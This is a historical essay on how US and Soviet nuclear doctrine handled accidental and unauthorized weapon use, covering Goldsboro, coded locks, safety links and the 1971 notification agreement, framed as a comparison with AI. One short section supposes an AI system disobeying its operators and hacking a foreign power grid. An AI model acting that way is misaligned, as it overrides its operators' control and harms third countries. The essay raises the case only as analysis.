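# How nuclear deterrence doctrine handled accidental and unauthorized use, and what it implies for AI

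## Deterrence, and the ways a nuclear weapon could be used without a government's decision

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. It was the central purpose of the American nuclear arsenal through the Cold War, but it can work only on governments that are weighing whether to attack. Nuclear weapons also create dangers that no government has chosen. A bomber carrying hydrogen bombs can crash, an officer can act without orders, or radar can show missiles that do not exist. From the late 1950s, American engineers and officials, and later their Soviet counterparts, developed locks, procedures and agreements to deal with such events.

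### What a threat of punishment needs

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens to impose a cost on whoever decides to commit an act, as when a government promises to burn an attacker's cities. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a government fortifies a border so that an invasion would stall. Most states mix the two, according to *What Deters and Why* (2018), from the American policy institute RAND. Denial matters before a war as well as during one, and *Beyond deterrence* (2023) treats the power to deny as shaping an attacker's calculation in advance. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) had already tried to cover both deterring a war and defending in one with a single theory.

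General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US nuclear bomber force, made a similar distinction in a speech that the historian William Burr (2020) summarizes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. LeMay argued that professional soldiers were deterred by an opponent's ability to destroy their long-range nuclear forces, although the public thought deterrence rested on fear for cities. This is closer to denial, but the other side will see that a force able to destroy its bombers on the ground can also strike first.

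The political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted in the RAND study *What Deters and Why*, describes deterrence by punishment as convincing someone that the expected punishment for an act outweighs its expected value. Let G be what a government expects to gain by attacking, C the harm that its rival threatens, and p the government's own estimate of the chance that the rival will carry out the threat. The government holds back if p × C is greater than G. All three quantities are the would-be attacker's beliefs, which is why the study emphasizes perception so heavily.

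Deterrence therefore requires someone who makes this comparison and knows about the threat. That person must also be able to hold back, and holding back must spare them the punishment. If they expect to suffer whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason for restraint. Increasing C does not help when any of these conditions is missing, and at least one was usually missing in the events that worried nuclear engineers.

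### Who decides, if anyone

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion caused by malfunction, fire, a crash or human error. There has never been one. Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts 36 "Broken Arrows", the US military's term for accidents involving nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. One of the closest calls came on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two four-megaton hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtains the release of secret government records, has published the engineers' analysis. One bomb's parachute opened and the weapon went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, except that a single switch was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later concluded that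 this model "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role in the B-52", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Deterrence could not have prevented an explosion at Goldsboro, because nobody had decided to cause one.

Unauthorized use is the deliberate firing of a weapon by someone who lacks the authority to order it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface. Valentin Savitsky, the commander of one submarine, believed he was under attack and did not know whether a world war had begun. According to Bennett, he ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer whose agreement he needed, persuaded him to surface and ask Moscow for orders. Firing the torpedo would have been Savitsky's decision, but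 American threats were meant to deter the Soviet government. Fear of starting a war would also do little to restrain a captain who thought one might already have begun.

The line between authorized and unauthorized use was blurry because presidents sometimes gave commanders authority in advance, a practice strategists call predelegation. Dwight Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency, for example if an attack had killed him. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) records that he was nervous about putting any of it on paper. A commander who fired under those instructions would have been acting with authority. LeMay, by contrast, told a member of a government advisory panel that he would strike first if he learned that Soviet forces were massing for an attack. Bennett relates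 that when LeMay heard this went against national policy, he replied, "It's my policy."

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. In 1979 a computer tape simulating a missile attack entered the live American warning system by mistake, and in 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and raised the alarm. Nobody on the side that appears to be attacking has decided anything. Only the people who receive the warning, such as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, and their government have decisions to make. Retaliation would punish a country for an attack it had not launched and so could not have refrained from.

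Inadvertent war is a war that a government starts because it misreads an accident, a false alarm or the other side's intentions. It has not happened between nuclear powers, but in November 1983 the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. According to Bennett, Western leaders evidently had no idea how seriously the Soviet leadership took the possibility that the exercise was cover for a surprise attack. In an inadvertent war, a government does decide to attack and knows about the threat of retaliation, but it may not believe that holding back will spare it from attack. A leader who is convinced that the missiles are coming anyway can see the enemy's destructive power as a reason to shoot first. The RAND researchers argue that, in general, deterrence fails as often because of an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as because of opportunism.

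One of these events can also cause another. Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia who studied weapons safety in 1959, worried that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", a line reproduced in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, and the weapons' conventional explosives went off. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like an attack on the base. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that it still takes somebody's decision to turn an accident into a war.

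It is hard to say how often accidental or unauthorized use has nearly happened. Bennett lists thirteen well-documented contexts for close calls, several with more than one incident. His list is weighted heavily toward the United States, which has declassified the most. Very little is public about Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so the known cases are a minimum.

### Why the problem became pressing in the later 1950s

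In 1950 an accidental nuclear explosion was close to impossible. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), by Sandia Corporation, the contractor that ran the Sandia laboratory, explains what changed. In the late 1940s crews kept a bomb's nuclear core completely separate from the rest of the weapon until the bomber was on its way to the target. Preparing for a strike took many hours, but this caused little concern because planners expected plenty of warning. When bombers crashed in Ohio and California in 1950, the conventional explosive in their bombs detonated, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion without the core in place. In the early 1950s automatic equipment began to insert the core during flight, which cut preparation to a few hours or less and still kept the parts separate in peacetime.

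Then designers started sealing the core inside the weapon to make the bomb more efficient. Around the same time, the stockpile grew so large that maintenance became a burden, and the military wanted "wooden" bombs that could be stored with little or no attention. Soviet delivery systems were also getting faster, which left less time for warning, so the United States began keeping a significant part of its stockpile ready for use within minutes. The Sandia engineers pointed out that sealed weapons, wooden weapons and alert weapons had separate origins but happened to fit together very well. Together, these changes made the arsenal far easier to use and removed its one nearly absolute safeguard, which was keeping the core separate from the weapon.

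Safety now had to come from engineering. A weapon had to be "one-point safe", which meant that if its conventional explosive went off at a single point, any nuclear yield would be no greater than the force of four pounds of high explosive. Its arming circuits also had to stay inert through fires, crashes and stray currents. Older weapons with separable cores were still in service. They were very safe with the core out, but the alert required it to be in, which made them in some ways less safe than the new ones.

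In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an inadvertent detonation "negligible", and that August an officer told Eisenhower in a briefing that, with proper controls, the probability "approaches zero". Carlson estimated the probability of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million. But his figure left out human error, which the Sandia Corporation engineers singled out two years later as the least understood major factor in nuclear safety.

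Those engineers sorted the hazards into equipment that fails by itself, equipment that fails because of fire or shock, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorized acts. The first three could lead to an accidental detonation. Deliberate acts were the growing worry. The engineers thought such an act could come from a saboteur, someone in a psychotic state, an ally's forces seizing American weapons stationed with them, or a crew that acted on faulty local intelligence or misjudged a nearby nuclear accident. The scheme covered what could happen to the weapon itself, so it did not include false alarms at distant radar stations.

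Allies appear in that list because the United States had been placing its nuclear weapons across their territory. In January 1958 a B-47 caught fire at an American base in Sidi Slimane, Morocco, and the plutonium in its weapon melted into the runway. Weeks later George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, wrote that accidents would become more likely as Western Europe "becomes saturated with nuclear stockpiles". American custody of the weapons could be weak. A rule barred any one person from firing the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, but at a closed hearing in February 1961 Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the Italians could hit the American officer with a blackjack and take his key. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that in late 1960 a senior member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised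 an American soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German aircraft if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them.

In the RAND memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves, an idea later implemented as the coded permissive action link.

### Always and never

A government that depends on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to work otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories has described the "never" half as ruling out detonation through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two requirements together the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear organizations, uses the phrase in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear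 weapons*, where he says American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

Serving one aim can harm the other. A bomb with its core stored in another building is very safe but takes hours to prepare. A coded switch can stop a rogue crew from using a weapon, but the Sandia Corporation engineers cautioned that an enemy who found a way to exploit such a system might disable a large part of the arsenal. Warning policy involved the same conflict. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Iklé, by then head of the US arms control agency, called launch on warning (firing after sensors report an attack but before the reported warheads land) "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, because the uncertainty would help deter an attack.

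But safety did not always reduce readiness. The Sandia engineers thought careful design could often make weapons safer with almost no effect on operations, and that a safer weapon might make a higher state of alert tolerable. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, wanted to remove the lanyards that pulled the safing pins out of bombs, because he thought other arrangements would work better operationally. Two years later, those lanyards pulled the pins as the aircraft broke apart at Goldsboro. Removing them, which the Air Force had already begun to do, improved both safety and readiness. Still, Carlson thought that readiness made absolute safety impossible and that the only course was to "play the percentages".

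### The comparison with AI

An AI crossing is an act by an AI system that breaches an internationally declared limit. The crossings discussed here are those no government ordered. For example, an AI system might disobey its operators and break into another country's power grid after states had declared such intrusions off limits.

Threatening to punish a government for an act like this has some of the same problems as threatening to punish it for a crashed bomber or a submarine captain out of contact, since the government did not choose the act. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a switch, may pick its own steps toward a goal, and a government may have had more say over how its companies built and tested the system than over what the system did on the day. This raises the questions of why the nuclear powers did not handle accidents mainly by threatening punishment, and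 how many of their reasons still apply when an AI system crosses the line.

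## Locks and safety devices built into the weapons

Fred Iklé worked on his 1958 study with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. They looked at both accidents and people who might fire a weapon on purpose without orders, and they thought a larger arsenal on higher alert would make both more likely. Iklé later wrote that deterrence can ward off deliberate attacks but "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". In the same passage, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon.

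The clean record was little help in estimating the risk of an accident. If crews had handled live bombs 10,000 times without an explosion, the risk each time could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual statistical rule. At that rate, handling bombs another 100,000 times would lead to about thirty explosions.

Deliberate unauthorized use is a different problem, because a switch that survives a fire will not stop a technician who knows which wires to join. Iklé and his colleagues proposed putting combination locks on the weapons and having at least two people at every critical control. They also wanted more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead inert until they detect the acceleration or air pressure of a real flight. These sensors protect mainly against mistakes on the ground, but they also make sabotage in a storage bunker harder.

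The weapons laboratories took up the idea quickly. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an insider's history of weapon safety, security and control, William Stevens (2001) traces a research program at the Livermore laboratory partly to Iklé's work. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos took an early coded switch to Washington to show members of Congress. In July 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed a mechanical and electronic "interlock" because he thought accidental detonation had a "finite probability", according to archival notes reprinted in OpEd News' *The U S Nuclear Presence*.

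### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks, then called "permissive links", for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. He acted on a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, dated eight days earlier. Both documents are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, in rising order of technical difficulty:

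- stopping a single psychotic person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during high tension or combat;
- making the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them by force.

He thought existing measures dealt at least partly with the psychotic individual. Protection against seizure needed more development. A captor would have time to work around the lock, so the weapon would have to destroy itself when he tried. Wiesner asked what the best available equipment could do and how fast the government could install it, without choosing one of these aims.

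The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, offered an electromechanical lock for most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. The lock was hard to fit to some bombs, so as a stopgap those would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The AEC offered nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that it was hard to fit with a lock. Troops might carry it close to the front, where they might well be tempted to use it.

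The AEC priced five programs for Wiesner, each wider than the one before.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
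| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV plus the American weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

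Kennedy chose option V. More than half of its cost, $13.2 million, was for weapons held by American forces, so he was treating unauthorized use as a problem with American forces as well as allies. But the order did not cover the bombers and missiles in the United States or the missile submarines. He also told the AEC to urgently study more advanced locks.

Wiesner wrote that the equipment would give probably decisive protection against psychotic individuals, and that it "would certainly deter unauthorized use" by troops holding the weapons in a crisis or in battle. This is deterrence by denial, because a battery commander who knows he cannot arm a shell gains nothing by trying, whatever he thinks of the penalty. In the earlier comparison of expected gain and expected punishment, the lock removes most of G and leaves C unchanged. The lock also works on people who make no such comparison, which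 is why Wiesner could expect it to protect against psychotic individuals as well as impatient commanders.

How well the lock prevented unauthorized use depended on who had the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, and that headquarters could even release it to the American officer guarding the weapon in the field. That would restore the earlier readiness, but also the earlier weak control. He made this point to reassure people who feared that the locks would leave NATO unable to fire. He added that headquarters could send an unlocking code wherever it could send an order to fire, and that any real control over the weapons presumably already required the ability to send such orders.

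### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch that keeps an essential circuit in the weapon open until someone enters the right code. Without the code, the crew of an alert aircraft can carry the weapon to its target but can't arm it. If the president orders its use, headquarters sends the code with the order. In Agnew's early version, two custodians ran a cable from a portable decoder to the weapon and turned knobs to enter four digits. Later aircraft bombs let the crew enter the code from a controller in the cockpit. After the correct code closes the switch, the crew still has to arm and release the bomb, and its other safety devices have to operate in the right order before it can explode.

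The mechanical locks of the early 1960s had five-digit combinations and blocked access to a part that the weapon needed. Someone with tools and enough time could try to cut the lock off or go around it. Putting a coded switch inside the warhead made bypassing it harder, since an intruder would have to open the weapon and find the right circuit.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would run through all of them in about 28 hours. Agnew's scheme split the code between the two custodians so that neither could open the weapon alone, but a custodian who knew two digits had only 100 possibilities left and could try them all in 17 minutes. Later designs therefore locked up after a limited number of tries. They also used longer codes. One type, fitted to the Lance missile and some later bombs and artillery shells, accepted any of six six-digit codes,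 which let commanders unlock selected weapons without releasing the rest. Someone with five random guesses would have about 30 chances in a million of unlocking such a switch.

Wiesner had wanted locks that could make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass them. Sandia Corporation engineers had proposed something similar for missiles in 1961, a coded system that would prevent arming and destroy a missile soon after an unauthorized launch. Livermore's design was the most resistant to tampering, and Sandia later adapted it when the AEC gave it the main responsibility for PALs. Custodians of some later weapons could also disable essential parts on command, so that an enemy about to capture a base would find the weapons unusable.

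While finishing the 1961 Sandia Corporation report, Stevens noticed that the manuals and training courses for military technicians described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail, which would have been very useful to anyone planning to bypass a lock. Technicians no longer needed much of this detail because they now replaced whole components instead of repairing them. He examined the manuals for two hydrogen bombs and counted how many copies the services planned to distribute.

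A PAL cannot stop someone who has the code from misusing the weapon. It also does not resolve the problem of predelegation, which is deciding when a commander should have the code in advance.

### Why locks could not replace accident safety

PALs and safety devices are both open switches in the arming circuit, but Sandia used separate hardware for them and handled them in separate parts of the laboratory. According to Stevens, a single switch could not do both jobs well because they require different timing. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while a PAL should close as soon as possible after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can get ready.

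The B61-5 bomb had a new safety switch that opened only when it received a special electrical pattern, but the old F-4 fighters that carried the bomb on alert in Europe could not send this pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practicable moment. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when crews loaded the bomb, which left the whole alert force in peacetime with only one of its two protections against accidental detonation. The bombs still had a PAL, but it was not designed to prevent detonation in a crash, as the bypassed switch was.

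The Goldsboro crash is the clearest example of the difference between locks and safety devices, because nobody aboard was trying to use a weapon. On the bomb whose parachute opened, a timer started the battery that supplied power for detonation, and only the arm/safe switch kept the firing signal from the detonators.

The other bomb's parachute failed, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. But when engineers recovered the arm/safe switch, its indicator had turned to "armed". According to the National Security Archive, the impact had rotated the indicator and also damaged the electrical contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. This bomb was further from exploding than the first, but the crash had disturbed the same kind of switch that had kept the first from exploding. The switch took its power from a 28-volt aircraft supply. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*,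 a 2014 paper by the Sandia engineer Weaver, notes several cases in which shorted wires or human error had left it armed in flight.

Sensors alone would not have solved this because, as Weaver points out, a barometer or accelerometer may be unable to tell a bomb that has fallen out of a disintegrating aircraft from one that the crew has dropped. The engineers needed a signal that came only from people who meant to use the weapon and that no accident was likely to reproduce.

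Stevens recounts that when the B-52 crashed, the kit for removing the lanyards that had pulled out the safing pins was already in the supply pipeline, waiting for the Air Force to install it. After the crash, the Air Force took bombs of this type off alert until crews had installed the kit. As far as Stevens knew, the safety community had no procedure for checking that such repairs reached the weapons on time, and there might still have been none when he wrote forty years later.

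### One in a million, and how to reach it

Before Goldsboro, officials had already been trying to decide how much risk they could accept. In 1955 an Army office compared accidental explosions with the floods, tornadoes and earthquakes of the previous fifty years. It argued that the country had survived those disasters and could survive explosions that did similar damage at a similar rate. The office accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an explosion above ten megatons and 1 in 125 for an explosion between one and ten kilotons.

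Martin Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, tried to reconstruct the arithmetic behind the Army's figures. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its yield to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb ten times as powerful should be about 4.6 times less likely to go off. The Army's figures roughly follow this rule, but their starting point, a comparison with natural disasters, makes less sense. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, and a bomb that explodes once in 100,000 years would have to kill 50 million people to match that, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman suspected sloppy work. For explosions below one kiloton, the Army would have accepted a one-in-twenty chance each year, or about a 39% chance of at least one in ten years. A 1957 military review also objected that people see natural disasters as unavoidable but would blame an accidental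 nuclear explosion on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set standards that are still essentially in force. In normal conditions, a weapon that has not received the signal to prepare it for arming may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating over its lifetime. In a crash, fire or other abnormal event, the limit is one in a million for each weapon and each accident. The same limit applies to one-point safety.

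The lifetime figure looks less extravagant when multiplied by the size of the arsenal. Ten thousand weapons at one in a billion each have a combined chance of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in a million per year if they last ten years. The risk from accidents depends on how many weapons are involved in them. In a year when one crash involved two bombs, as at Goldsboro, the accident standard would allow a risk of about two in a million.

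Sandia's new safety department soon found that it could not show whether existing weapons met the standard. Too few weapons had been in accidents to draw statistical conclusions, and crashes and fires vary too much to test them all. The engineers instead burned and crushed real components, and found that circuit boards melted and made new connections and that switches closed on impact. They showed the remains to visiting Pentagon officials in what colleagues called the "burned board room."

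In the resulting design, as Weaver describes it, a metal barrier around the detonators and other critical components keeps out stray electrical energy. The arming signal enters through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that lets it through only after receiving a long, distinctive pattern. The weapon does not store this pattern, so an accident cannot release it from inside the weapon, and the crew or missile has to supply it deliberately. One wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently in its safe position.

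No barrier can survive every fire, so the engineers also put a "weak link" inside it, a part designed to fail early. It might be a firing component with a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier and strong link would give way. In a fuel fire the weak link should fail first, leaving the bomb unable to produce a nuclear explosion even if current later reached its interior. It works like a fuse that blows before the wiring catches fire, except that it can't be replaced.

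The last part is independence. It is practically impossible to test one device enough times to prove that it fails only once in a million accidents. It is easier to show that each of two devices fails no more than once in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The chance that both devices fail depends almost entirely on whether their failures are unrelated. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of the first device comes from a crushing impact that also breaks the second. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs get more complex. In 1960 and again in 1975, scientists at Los Alamos considered a related problem, which they called POPCORN: whether one detonation might set off other weapons stored or carried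 nearby.

At Goldsboro, a strong link would have required a signal pattern that the aircraft was most unlikely to produce as it broke up, however many pins came out on the way down. That makes it a much better safeguard than a switch that responded to ordinary aircraft power. The one-in-a-million figure still rests on engineering argument, models and tests, and no one can confirm it by counting accidents.

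### The armed services' objections

Military officers resisted these devices, often for sensible reasons and sometimes out of pride. Every extra switch is another part that can break in wartime. When Sandia proposed environmental sensors for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that they would make the warheads less reliable. The engineers hurt their case by calling the sensors "goofproofers". According to a passage from Stevens's history that the National Security Archive quotes, Air Force officers "bluntly informed" them that the service had no "goof off" personnel.

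Locks against deliberate misuse were even more sensitive, because they implied that a trained officer might disobey. Stevens remembers that Donald Cotter and Leon Smith, who led the early work on PALs at Sandia, shared the technology with only a few people because of "extreme sensitivities with the military services". When Stevens coordinated the 1961 safety report, he tried to remove Livermore's forceful case for an extreme version of the lock. Marvin Gustavson of Livermore told him that the laboratory would withdraw its endorsement if he kept rewording the text. The final report made only a mild recommendation to investigate ways of making weapons "more tamper-resistant".

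Devices to prevent accidents were adopted even more slowly than locks. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. Officials at the Pentagon and the AEC mostly delayed. When they saw the burned circuit boards, some, including Cotter, who by then was at the Pentagon, were so angry that Stevens thought "their comments defied reason". A few years later the Defense Department accepted in principle that four weapons needed urgent attention. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia engineers first recommended the strong-link and weak-link design, only half of the stockpile had it. That year Defense Secretary Richard Cheney barred one short-range missile from alert bombers in peacetime, after a senator took an interest and the Washington Post reported on its safety problems.

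Submarines were the largest gap in the use of locks. Kennedy's order covered carrier aircraft in European waters but left out missile submarines, where the Navy had a stronger case against locks. A submerged submarine may have trouble receiving messages, and an enemy that destroyed the headquarters holding the codes could leave the whole fleet unable to fire. On surface ships, the Navy had long kept a removable weapon component with the local commander, but it thought doing the same for submarine missiles would reduce their readiness intolerably. Its submarines relied instead on requiring several people to act together, and they had no lock that needed an outside code until the late 1990s.

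An outside safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile exposed a weakness in procedures of this kind. A knowledgeable crew member could get around the crew's shared control by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits, and send a missile into powered flight. The Navy proposed a fix, but Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought it inadequate, and Walske agreed. The Navy then had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet.

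Britain also went without coded locks on its own weapons. In 2007 the BBC program Newsnight reported that Royal Air Force crews had armed the WE.177 bomb, which stayed in service until 1998, with a cylindrical key like a bicycle lock's. British missile submarines can still launch without a code from outside. The Royal Navy objected to locks in the 1960s partly because they would suggest that its officers might defy orders. American officers had felt much the same about goofproofers.

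The best-known story about the locks concerns the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locking it until a feasibility report was ready, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missile later got launch locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. He said one step on his launch checklist was to make sure the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force denied Blair's account, telling Congress in 2014 that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

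No public document settles the matter. Blair had worked in the launch centers and gave a detail that other crews could have disputed. Read strictly, the Air Force's denial is about enabling a missile, while Blair complained about how the panels were set in peacetime. If he was right, the crews of that period still had to act in pairs, but the lock added no further protection. Every crew would have known the code, the most extreme case of Wiesner's remark that any level of command could hold it.

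### People, screening and military law

The two-person rule was older than the PAL and in some ways more general. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates it to the late 1950s. The rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon and requires at least two people to fire one. Engineers later built the idea into bombers. Safety experts thought the existing panel for arming the bombs was too easy to use, so they added a separate cockpit switch that a second crew member had to operate.

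Requiring two people to fire a weapon works well against one person's mistake or breakdown. If two officers each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of trying to fire without authority in a given year, the chance that both would try that year would be one in 100 million. But two officers in one launch center see the same false information and live under the same strain. They can persuade or threaten each other, and an outsider can overpower one of them, as Congressman Holifield had said of the officers with the Jupiter keys. The rule also works only if neither person can do the other's part.

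In the 1980s, computerized exercises for the Army's Pershing II missile ran the countdown to one second before takeoff and then stopped. Stevens thought this made a deliberate unauthorized launch too easy and formally dissented from the Army's plan. An Army captain, John Wagner, found the solution, a device on the missile's first stage that stayed safe until it received a coded signal.

Screening was meant to keep dangerous people away from the weapons. In November 1962 the Defense Department ordered all the services to screen anyone who would control or handle them. Officials then confirmed an incident they had kept quiet since 1958, according to Realtime 1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*. A sergeant who maintained nuclear weapons had threatened to fire his pistol at a bomb in an attempt to kill himself, and his supervisors had talked him out of it.

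Military law reinforced these safeguards. An American who fired a nuclear weapon without authority would have faced, at the very least, a court-martial for disobeying orders, and commanders could punish much smaller breaches of the handling rules. Because the person punished would be the one who had made the decision, the threat could plausibly restrain a bored technician or an officer tempted to skip a procedure. It would do little to deter the sergeant with the pistol, who wanted to die, or a crew that believed war had begun and its headquarters was gone. Iklé and Wiesner worried most about people like these, and the locks and the two-person rule were meant to stop them.

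### Sharing the locks with rivals

The United States had a reason to want Soviet weapons under better control, because one fired by a rogue officer would have been as dangerous to Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new American locks in a public speech at an arms-control conference, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. He could explain the principle without giving away much, because someone who knows that a weapon has a coded switch still needs the code to unlock it.

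More detailed help is riskier. Weaver reports that a Sandia study and a NATO workshop in the mid-1990s both favored talks on safety among the five recognized nuclear states, preferably informal, on the view that a formal summit would do more harm than good. Both also recognized that an exchange might reveal unrelated secrets or help a rival make its weapons readier and more reliable. Safety devices could increase readiness because, as the Sandia Corporation engineers remarked, a safer weapon can make a higher state of alert tolerable. If a rival used American safety devices to keep more of its force on alert, the risk of a mistaken launch might rise while the risk of an accidental detonation fell. Weaver still favors more sharing, including with India and Pakistan.

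Helping another country lock its nuclear weapons can be hard, as Pakistan shows. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons after the attacks of September 2001. The United States provided equipment and training but decided against sharing permissive action links (PALs), because of legal limits and because the technology could reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

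In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in such cases the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sophisticated safety systems depend on practical know-how that engineers have to teach one another. This requires contact and trust between the laboratories that guard their countries' weapon designs most closely.

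## The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement and the duty to notify

Locks make unauthorized use of a weapon less likely, but they don't help a foreign government that sees a missile coming and has to guess whether it is under attack. Radar shows where the missile is going but not who decided to fire it. The government that owns the missile can usually find that out first, so the obvious remedy is for it to tell the other side quickly.

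### The hotline and the two working groups

Until 1963, it was hard for Washington and Moscow to notify each other quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, their messages took hours to get through. Both countries had already proposed better communication between heads of government in their 1962 disarmament plans, but the Soviet Union would not agree to it separately from the rest of its program, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December 1962, the United States argued that governments could adopt such measures one at a time. The two sides signed a memorandum setting up a direct link on 20 June 1963.

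The hotline carried written messages by teletype over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The American proposal reserved it for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy but did not otherwise specify its uses. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean. But the memorandum did not oblige either government to send a message, and after an accident the government at fault may well prefer to say nothing until it knows more.

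During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, side discussions showed that both governments worried about accidental war, and the delegations set up two working groups, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. One worked on exchanging information after a nuclear incident, and the other on improving the hotline. Moscow also proposed joint action against nuclear provocation by third states, which Washington refused. On 30 September 1971 the governments signed what is usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, along with a second agreement that added satellite circuits to the hotline. Both took effect that day, about eight months before the first SALT limits on weapons were ready for signature.

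### What the articles require

Article 1 commits each country to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary". The United States could therefore leave its missile submarines without coded locks and still comply, if it judged the locks unnecessary.

The central duty, in Article 2, is for the two countries to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the duty covers unexplained incidents, a government should not wait until it has worked out the cause. The country whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

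The duty applies only if both conditions hold, and the country with the problem usually judges whether they do. If a country's bomber crashed on its own territory and the country was confident that the bombs could not explode, it could reasonably decide that it did not have to notify the other side.

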